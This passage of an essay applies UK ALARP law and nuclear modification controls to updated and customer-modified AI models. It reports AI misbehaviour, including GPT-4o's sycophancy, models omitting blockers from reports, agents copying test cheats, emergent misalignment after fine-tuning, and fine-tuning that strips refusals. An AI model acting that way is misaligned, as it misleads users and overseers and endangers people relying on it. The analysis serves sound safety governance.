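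The argument does have some force as a claim about demonstration. If its premises are true, no single document can show that a model's risks are ALARP for every use and every future version. How much this matters depends on who has to demonstrate what. ONR notes that no law explicitly requires a dedicated ALARP document, although any dutyholder may have to produce evidence in court. The UK government also reports that the nuclear industry sometimes finds ALARP hard to determine and to evidence, so the difficulty would not be unique to AI developers.

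### Section 40 and the burden of proof

Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, anyone charged with breaching a duty limited by what is reasonably practicable has to show that they had taken every reasonably practicable step. In most other criminal trials, the defendant can stay silent and leave the prosecution to prove its case.

LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008), a summary of the leading House of Lords decision, explains that prosecutors must still first prove that the employer did not achieve the result the Act describes. Under section 3, this means proving that the employer's activities exposed someone to a risk. Prosecutors do not have to identify the precaution that the employer should have taken, though they must give fair notice of what they allege. Once they have proved the risk, the employer is guilty unless it shows that nothing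 more was reasonably practicable.

In the nursing home case, the company and one of its directors tried to weaken this rule. They argued that an accused employer should only have to raise the issue, and the prosecution should then have to prove that more was practicable. The Court of Appeal refused them permission to appeal and followed *R v Davies*, an earlier case about a subcontractor crushed by a reversing digger. The court in *Davies* accepted that a jury might convict an employer while still in reasonable doubt about whether the employer could have done more. It thought this was fair because people who run a business for gain choose to enter a regulated field and know the relevant facts. It added that in a complicated case the defendant might be the only one with the relevant expertise.

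That reasoning fits an AI developer quite well, since outsiders know far less than it does about how it trained and tested its model. It fits less well where the cause lies in a customer's scaffold or in model behaviour that nobody can explain. Ministers also gave another reason at the time. When an MP asked in 1975 for the burden of proof to move back to the prosecution, the employment minister Harold Walker replied that defendants "will already have considered" what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). A developer that had changed its filters overnight without assessing the effect would not have done this.

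A failure to demonstrate can therefore lead to a conviction. But section 40 requires much less than the four-step argument implies. The accused has to prove its point only on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), and that point concerns the past. Suppose the pump assistant gives a dangerous answer, a fitter is injured, and a prosecutor charges the model's developer, assuming the Act applies to the developer. The court would look at the version running that day, what the developer knew and what it had done. It would not require a demonstration covering next year's model or the model's use in schools.

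To defend itself, the developer would need to know which weights, instructions and filters produced the answer. It would also need a record of the other measures it had considered and its reasons for rejecting them. If the charge covered several months, the developer would need both for every version that ran in that time. Unrecorded changes to the model would damage the defence most.

### Plants without one fixed use

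The premise that a system needs a fixed configuration and a stated use is also false for some hazardous plants that operators routinely justify. A multi-purpose batch chemical plant makes drug ingredients, dyes or pesticides in one set of vessels and changes product every few weeks. When the company installs the vessels, it may not know what it will make in them five years later.

It does know what the vessels can withstand. Each has a maximum pressure, a certain cooling capacity and a vent of a certain size. Before the plant makes a new product, chemists run the reaction on a small scale and measure the heat it gives off. Suppose that it releases 200 kilojoules for each kilogram of mixture, and that warming a kilogram by 1°C takes 2 kilojoules. If the cooling failed before any of this heat had escaped, the temperature would rise by:

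200 ÷ 2 = 100°C

A batch that starts at 60°C would therefore reach 160°C. If the mixture begins to decompose violently at 220°C, the margin is 60°C. If it decomposes at 140°C, the operator must change the recipe, perhaps by adding one ingredient so slowly that little of it builds up unreacted, or reject the product. The operator would also check for toxic gases, corrosion and residue from the previous product. The safety argument combines permanent limits on the equipment with a fresh assessment of each product.

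Research reactors work in a similar way, producing neutrons for whichever experiment comes next. Imperial College London's CONSORT reactor, which shut down in 2012, was used to irradiate samples, make radioactive isotopes and train students. The operator limits how far any experiment may disturb the chain reaction, how much heat it may generate and what would escape if its container broke. An experiment within these limits can go ahead after a check, but one outside them needs a new justification.

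According to ONR, one condition of British nuclear licences covers modifications to existing facilities and experiments on them, and requires adequate documents to justify their safety. Under the same arrangements, an operator can justify a temporary modification that takes the plant outside its normal envelope, as long as the operator defines the operations and limits how long they last.

The premise therefore needs to be weakened. An operator can justify a system that changes if they have stated a range of configurations and uses, can tell whether each new one falls inside that range, and can refuse any that does not. General-purpose models might still fail this weaker requirement, but for reasons that developers can address.

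One difficulty is measuring potential harm. A chemist can learn a lot about a new reaction from the heat it gives off, but no single quantity measures how much harm a model could do in a new job. Capability tests are the closest substitute, but they reveal little about everyday errors. Refusing a change is even harder. A developer can hold back its own update if it fails a test, but it usually has no chance to assess a customer's new use before it begins, because the customer can start one by writing a few lines of instructions. A chemical company could not sustain its safety argument either if it let customers put whatever they liked into its vessels.

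The software firm that sells the pump assistant is in a better position, because the assistant has one stated use and the firm can test it on pump questions whose correct answers the firm already knows. If the developer lets the firm stay on a fixed version for a while, the firm can also run the same tests on each new version before any fitter relies on it, and refuse a version that does worse.

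## When an updated model counts as a different model

The firm that sells the pump assistant can refuse a worse version of the model only if it knows the model has changed. Developers often change a model without changing its name, and sometimes without telling anyone. The firm's test results may then come from a model its customers no longer use.

For safety purposes, an updated AI model is still the same model if the evidence from its last assessment applies to it. Nuclear plants also change while keeping the same name. Over forty years, an operator may replace most of a plant's pumps, cables and control equipment, and nobody considers it a new plant. Its safety case stays valid because the operator assessed each replacement and updated the case to match.

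### What can change under one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience but that the supplier does not publicly disclose. New weights are only one example. The table lists six common kinds of change and how far a customer can prevent each by "pinning", or requesting one fixed version by its full name. The entries are a rough guide because suppliers differ.

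| Change | What the supplier does | Does pinning prevent it? | What a customer might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trains the model further | Usually, if the supplier keeps its word | Different answers to the same test questions |
| Compression | Stores the weights less precisely to save money | Not always | Small losses of accuracy |
| System instructions | Adds, removes or rewords instructions | Not in the developer's own apps | Changes in tone, length or refusals |
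| Routing | Sends some requests to another model | Only if every request reaches the pinned version | Uneven quality |
| Filters | Changes which requests or answers it blocks | No | Ordinary requests fail, or forbidden ones succeed |
| Reasoning budget | Changes how much working the model does before it answers | Only where the customer can set it | Faster but poorer answers |

Many model names are aliases, which the developer can point to a newer version at any time. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample also offered dated or numbered versions. Five documented a version that customers could pin, but only two published a list of which version each alias currently pointed to.

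Even with a pinned version, outsiders must trust the developer, because none of the nine gave them a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety report. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not connect those names to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a version customers can request. Anthropic came closest by naming the fixed version it had evaluated, although some of its dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal versions.

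A closer link between a model's version label and its contents is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so any alteration produces a different code. Under ALARP, a developer that declined to offer something similar would need a reason, and it could not argue that nobody does this, since Replicate already does.

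### Detecting a silent update

The best-known early evidence of change is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Each version had to classify 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, as prime or composite. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while that of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so it got about half of them right. It also no longer showed its working when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

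The first version of the study used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to this in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". On their account, neither model could tell primes from composites, and the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability.

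The 84% accuracy in the revised study seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because a model that always guessed "prime" would get only half the answers right. The choice of composites probably explains much of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and therefore easy.

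A fitter who receives a wrong answer is in the same danger whether the model has lost an ability or merely stopped using it. The distinction matters more for an inability argument, which rests on what a model cannot do. If an update only weakens the model's refusals, it can expose a dangerous ability that was there all along. (Developers now also use later training to add abilities, so an update can change both.)

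Chen and colleagues compared two versions labelled with different dates, so their results do not show that a pinned version changed. Later researchers have tested for such changes more directly by comparing a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model, or with the same service's earlier answers, and calculating how likely such differences would be if the model were the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had published.

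Repeating such tests every hour would be expensive if each needed many long answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour, recorded these values for the first token of the reply, and compared one day's averages with the next. Suppose that three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 on the first day and −0.7, −1.2 and −3.4 on the second. The mean difference is:

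(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.3

These values fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers flagged a change only if the difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above that service's recent average. They monitored 189 services from ten providers for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. None was among OpenAI's 19 services, which suggests that a careful supplier can keep a version stable. Thirty-four of the 37 involved models with published weights, which many companies host. Two hosts refused to give details when asked, and one of them said it makes changes regularly.

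Only about a quarter of the accessible services reported log probabilities, so a follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), uses prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens. A tiny change in the weights makes a model that used to alternate between two answers start giving only one. Daily checks on 53 services over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a host's public notice that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

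Resellers pass requests on to other companies' models and could also substitute a cheaper one. To detect this, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a service to pick repeatedly from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, since models differ in which items they pick most often. Their test usually detected a complete substitution among 16 models with 250 requests, costing under five US cents for the models they priced. At its 5% significance level, an honest service would still fail about one test in 20, or roughly 18 a year if tested daily. The test also cannot distinguish a substituted model from a changed prompt or an added tool.

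Cheap tests like these can usefully signal that a model has changed, but a different reply to the letter "x" doesn't show whether its advice about pumps has changed. Tests of the relevant behaviour cost more and are harder to interpret. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) examined how ChatGPT models respond to simulated users who are sliding into delusion. In August 2025, the GPT-5 model supplied to software firms showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio under the same model name was roughly reversed. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, with another AI model as the judge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds that OpenAI could point that name at updated versions, so the result is a warning about aliases, not pinned models.

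*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that deployers automatically check each update against set safety and performance standards and adopt it only if it passes. This works when the old version remains available during the tests. If the developer changes the model under the same name, fitters may be using the new version before the deployer has tested it.

### Updates that went wrong

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had already released five major updates under the same name in about a year. For each one, staff tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the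 result.

This time the adjustments included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes to memory and to how recent the data was. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the positive results and launched it.

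OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be "fairly subtle". It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a launch.

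In a more recent case, the weights did not change. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained of poor results for about six weeks in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the product around the model caused the problem. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because long waits made the program appear frozen. According to The Decoder, internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users disagreed and the company reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, a change to how the product stored earlier work introduced a bug. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy, which made the code worse, and removed the instruction four days later.

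The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints were inconsistent. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and at first neither internal use nor testing reproduced the problems. Pinning the model would not have helped, because the model had not changed.

Some changes are unintended. In 2025, Anthropic's servers misrouted some requests, and the error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour (InfoQ, 2025). A list of approved updates would not have included this error, so a developer who wants to show which system produced an answer has to monitor the servers as well as record its decisions.

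### How a nuclear operator handles modifications

Licence Condition 22 covers modifications and experiments at licensed nuclear sites in Britain. ONR's *LC22*, a guide for inspectors reissued in April 2026, defines modifications broadly to include repairs and replacements, changes to procedures or safety-related software, and changes to the safety case itself. The operator may not begin a modification until the right people have approved its safety assessment. More serious modifications need more independent review, and ONR can require its own consent or order work to stop.

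Operators sort each modification into one of four categories by what could happen if it were badly designed or carried out wrongly, rather than by its expected effect. They normally assume that no safety system would limit the harm. The AI equivalents in the last column are only suggestions, as ONR has none.

| Category | Possible result of a bad change | A comparable AI change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or A | A large increase in risk, such as a dose above 5 mSv off site | Altering the filters that block help with biological weapons |
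| 2 or B | A significant hazard on site but a low one outside | Retraining how the model answers distressed users |
| 3 or C | A minor hazard inside a building | Adjusting the style of a tool that drafts routine letters |
| 4 or D | At most a hazard in the immediate work area | Changing the layout of the app |

OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be "fairly subtle" and judged it on that basis. This method would have put it in a higher category because the training signals OpenAI adjusted shaped how the model treated everyone who confided in it. Similarly, a seemingly trivial instruction to give shorter answers could lead the pump assistant to leave out the reminder to isolate the pump.

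Operators also keep a register of current and planned modifications and must prevent conflicting ones from going ahead at the same time. These practices would have been useful for Claude Code, where three overlapping changes made each other harder to find. Temporary modifications need a label, a time limit and a plan for returning the plant to its approved state. OpenAI made a temporary modification when it rewrote the system instructions on a Sunday night.

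In the nuclear system, ONR accepts rapid review of urgent modifications, provided that the operator still justifies them and checks them independently where necessary. Minor changes should not normally reach ONR. A similar system for AI would help developers who might object that they cannot wait weeks for approval when someone has just found a way past their filters. The heavier burden would fall on developers who make many potentially serious changes.

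### When developers must reassess a model

No British regulator has set a similar rule for AI models. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the independent evaluator METR counted twelve companies that had published their own policies on severe risks. Nine of them said when or how often they would test their models. They typically test during training, before release and afterwards. Most of the policies set capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one.

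Public rules have moved in the same direction. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Both concern the level a model has reached, whereas Licence Condition 22 applies to the change itself. A fixed level has the clear advantage that a developer cannot avoid it by splitting a large change into small updates. But somebody has to measure the model after each update, and an update can do a lot of harm without moving the model to another level, as one update to GPT-4o did.

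The EU also treats safety as a task that continues after release. The AI Act requires developers to document and monitor their models, and the code adds measures for reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall object that such rules rely on words like "material" and "substantial" without making clear which changes require a new evaluation. The European Commission gives a figure based on the computing power used for a modification, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning, and developers can rewrite system instructions or loosen a filter with almost no computing power.

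Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

- A developer would repeat the full evaluation if a capability score or the model's refusals shifted beyond a set amount, or if a new dangerous capability appeared.
- It would update its documents if the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drifted too far.
- It would publicly log any change to components such as filters, routing, tools or system instructions within a fixed period.

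The third trigger is the most similar to the nuclear register, and it would have covered all three deliberate changes to Claude Code. It is weaker in one respect, because developers would have to log a change for customers but wouldn't have to justify it first. A developer could loosen an important filter and only have to log the change, unless its tests happened to detect the effect on refusals. Sorting component changes by the harm they could do would fix this weakness. Abraham and Bucknall also accept that developers may learn to do well on a fixed set of prompts while their models' behavior changes on other prompts, and they suggest changing the prompts regularly or keeping some private.

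### Small changes that add up

A trigger based on the size of an update can fail even if every measurement is accurate. Suppose that a developer carries out a full assessment whenever an update raises a measured capability by more than 10% over the previous version. It then releases twelve updates that each raise the capability by 8%. None requires an assessment, but together they multiply the capability by:

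1.08¹² ≈ 2.5

A model that could complete 20 out of 100 hacking tasks would now complete about 50, but the safety case would still describe the earlier version.

The solution is to compare each update with the last version that the developer fully assessed. The first update is 8% better than that version, so the developer can release it without a full assessment. The second is 16.6% better (1.08² ≈ 1.166), so the developer must fully assess it before release. Later updates are then compared with that second update. The table shows the results for all twelve updates under different rules.

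| Assessment required when the gain exceeds | Full assessments | Largest gain released without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% over the previous version | 0 | 152% |
| 10% over the last assessed version | 6 | 8% |
| 25% over the last assessed version | 4 | 17% |
| 50% over the last assessed version | 2 | 47% |

The first rule sets no limit on the unassessed gain, because the developer can always add another small update, while the other rules cap it at the stated percentage. A developer that finds six assessments too many can choose a higher threshold, but must then show that the model would still be safe with the larger gain.

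The same correction works for other measures. A developer might measure "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for more efficient methods, and reassess the model after a fourfold increase. Two updates that each doubled effective compute would trigger a reassessment if the developer compared each version with the last assessed one, but no number of such updates would if it compared each version only with the one before. Either way, changes to filters and instructions would not affect this measure.

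Comparing an updated model with an older version also helps separate real improvement from chance. On the hacking test, an 8% improvement raises the score from 20 tasks to between 21 and 22, while luck alone could easily move it by four. The gain from one such update is hard to detect, but the total gain after several is clear. To measure it, the developer has to keep the assessed version usable, with its original filters and instructions, and run the same tests on both versions.

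It also has to track more than capability. If each of the twelve updates raised the number of dangerous requests getting past the filters by 8%, that number would also grow by a factor of 2.5. If harm rose in proportion to both capability and the number of these requests, it would be more than six times as great (2.5 × 2.5), even though each update looked small on either measure. ONR tells inspectors to consider the combined effects of modifications and to make sure that operators do not split a serious modification into parts to give it a lower category.

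A threshold can detect only the changes that someone measures. OpenAI tested the combined GPT-4o update but had no launch test for the behaviour that went wrong. A developer could use part of every assessment to test behaviour that nobody meant to change, such as how readily the model agrees with a fitter who is mistaken.

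## Fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds added by customers

A developer can reassess all its own updates and still know nothing about its customers' changes. The software firm behind the pump assistant might fine-tune the model on old maintenance records, connect it to the work-order system and later split the work among several copies. The developer tested none of these setups. Only some of its evidence will still apply to them, and the size of the customer's change is a poor guide to which evidence does.

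### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the customer means no harm. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They briefly trained each model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with useful answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests that the developers' policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the replies for harm. The table gives the share of replies with the worst rating.

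| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

(The "before" figures for each model differ because the researchers used different system instructions with each collection.) Training designed to remove the safeguards did much more damage, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo it cost less than 20 US cents.

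Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest. In a safety case, a developer's refusal tests are evidence only about the weights it tested. An inability argument is more likely to hold after fine-tuning, because a few thousand everyday instructions are unlikely to teach a model how to attack a power station. But the developer must have measured what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, because fine-tuning, like an update, can expose an ability that refusals had hidden.

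### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Nature* published their work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw, then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, whereas the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Some told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

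Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a model trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The effect therefore depended on both the flawed code and whether the user had asked for it, so someone checking only the answers in a training set could miss the problem.

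Domingues and colleagues ran one of the newest and largest replications. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out any item on the same subject as the training data. Because some models already behaved badly quite often, they measured each increase as a share of the largest increase possible. If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the result is:

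(0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

On this scale, the average increase ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, barely changed. A customer who switches base models therefore cannot assume the same training data will be as safe as before.

The extreme results for Ministral and Qwen3.8 both need caveats. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on ordinary capability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left much of it unchanged, so another method might affect it more. The researchers also trained each combination only once.

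Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A deployer who repeated only this well-known test could conclude that nothing had changed. Asking each question only once would also be a mistake, because *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when researchers sample their answers again.

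### Whether anyone can predict the damage

A deployer could avoid some testing if it knew in advance which training data would do harm, but researchers disagree about why some data does. In one popular account, a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including villains, and fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens the villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found internal features that fit this account. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal.

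Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each test prompt lay to the training data inside the model. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its answers afterwards.

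This is useful to the software firm even if the dispute over characters is never settled. Questions about pumps are closest to its maintenance records, so if the records contain bad advice, the pump answers are probably where the harm will be greatest and where testing should start. But the correlation only ranks prompts, so it doesn't give the firm a failure rate to put in a safety case.

The training method matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. A low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights brought out the misaligned character, while retraining all the weights on the same data did not. Inspecting the records beforehand is therefore not enough, and the firm would have to test the finished model.

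### Tools, reasoning time and scaffolds

A scaffold can change what a model achieves without changing its weights. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that most of the techniques it surveyed for improving a finished model, including tools and better prompting, improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Letting a model work longer also helps, and requires no special skill from the person running it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had models attack simulated computer networks and found that raising their budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

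A more recent example comes second-hand from an anonymous commenter in kibae's *GPT-6 Astra*, an online discussion thread. The commenter quotes the published scorecard for ARC-AGI-3, a test made of puzzle games. The scorecard lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and gives an estimate of around 30% for the same model with different software around it.

Developers know that customers' additions can make a model more capable than it was in testing. METR found that seven of the twelve published safety policies include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. A developer can give the model good tools and plenty of time, then add the buffer that Buhl and colleagues proposed for later scaffolds. The result is a suitably pessimistic assumption about dangerous capabilities, because most customers will have worse tools than the testers.

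The same assumption errs on the safe side for the other risk but is optimistic for everyday mistakes. If the developer measured accuracy with an excellent search tool, and the pump assistant's search often returns the manual for the wrong pump, the fitter will get worse advice than the published results suggest. The software firm therefore has to repeat the accuracy tests with its own search tool.

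Scaffolds can also make a model safer. In two tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

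That result is good evidence about Codex, but a firm that buys the same model and builds its own scaffold does not get those instructions unless it writes something similar. Without them, its pump assistant might fail to open a manual and answer from memory without telling the fitter. Adding a few lines of instructions takes almost no effort, so under ALARP the firm would struggle to justify leaving them out once OpenAI had published the result.

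### Groups of agents

Customers increasingly have several agents work together, often copies of a single model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a team behaves as safely as one agent working alone. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight programmers.

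The researchers gave them two goals that nobody could meet together: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. The lowest possible average cost was:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents had to choose between safety and money, and teams usually gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and about one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A deployer could not have predicted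 how a team would perform from the single agent's results or from the gap on another task.

In transcripts of the sepsis task, agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, tested the whole program less often, and were less likely to fix it when they noticed that it would harm patients. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that these habits account for 84% of the gap on that task, though the link was weaker for news articles. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. British nuclear law gives one licence holder prime responsibility for much the same reason.

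All five models came from Anthropic, and the tasks required a choice that real projects may avoid. Still, naming a safety lead is a small change, and a deployer would need a reason to run a team without one.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents also copy cheating from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, whose programming problems included a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

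The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. When they stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents whose instructions lacked that sentence and who saw no teammate's work. A customer could easily write that sentence without suspecting that it affects safety.

Cheats spread among the agents even when they were caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, the rate of cheating after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without. The choice of model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the percentages cannot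 be used to predict how often teams of agents in actual use will cheat. The experiments still show that a developer can test a single agent thoroughly and miss how a group behaves.

### Who becomes responsible after a change

The EU's AI Act places its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the original developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a customer that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. The customer's duties then cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the customer cannot find out how much computing power the original training used, the cutoff is one third of a fixed threshold instead.

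The fine-tuning experiments are a hard test for this rule. For a model of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text. Suppose that the original model learned from 18 trillion tokens, and that a customer fine-tunes it once on 6,000 examples of 300 tokens each, as many examples as Betley and colleagues used. The customer's share of the original compute is:

(6,000 × 300) ÷ 18,000,000,000,000 = 1 in 10 million

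The customer could use more than three million times as much compute before becoming a provider, although fine-tuning on a dataset of that size was enough to make GPT-4o recommend violence. New tools and scaffolds would not count.

The rule is sensible in that a fixed threshold is easy to check and spares small firms from producing a developer's paperwork for a model they have hardly altered. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. Other parts of the Act can also make a company responsible for a high-risk product if it substantially modifies the product or changes its purpose. But the one-third compute threshold only allocates paperwork, and a modification that falls below it may still invalidate the old safety evidence.

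British health and safety law has no such threshold, and two companies can owe a duty at once. The software firm chose to fine-tune the model and connect it to work orders, so it would have to justify those choices. The developer might also owe a duty if it sells fine-tuning as a service, because Qi and colleagues made weaker refusals a foreseeable result in 2023. (How the two divide the safety case, and how far the developer may rely on a customer's written undertakings, are separate problems.)

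A better trigger would be based on ONR's approach to plant modifications, which sorts them by what could happen if they were done badly. A firm that fine-tunes a model to draft marketing copy might need only a quick check. A firm whose model advises people working on pressurised equipment would repeat its refusal and accuracy tests after any fine-tuning or significant scaffold change, however little computing power the change used.

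It would also need evidence for the controls around the model, such as monitoring, backups and human oversight, which Habli and colleagues place in their argument about the wider system.

### Developer services and downloaded weights

A developer that fine-tunes models for its customers can still reduce the risk by screening the training data, testing the finished model, running filters around it and withdrawing it if necessary. It can also mix safety examples into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of these to the Alpaca data, the share of worst-rated replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, so adding more did not restore the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. The developer would therefore need to combine several of these measures.

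Once a customer has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all these options. But it had full control over whether to publish them and could foresee that people would alter them. This weakens any argument that later changes fall outside its ALARP duty because it can't control them.

The developer would therefore have to make its whole argument before release, and that argument would have to cover modified versions of the model. For a severe risk such as help with biological weapons, the developer could assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, and assess what the model could do without them. If the result is worrying, it could leave the dangerous material out of the training data, release a less capable model or keep the weights on its own computers.

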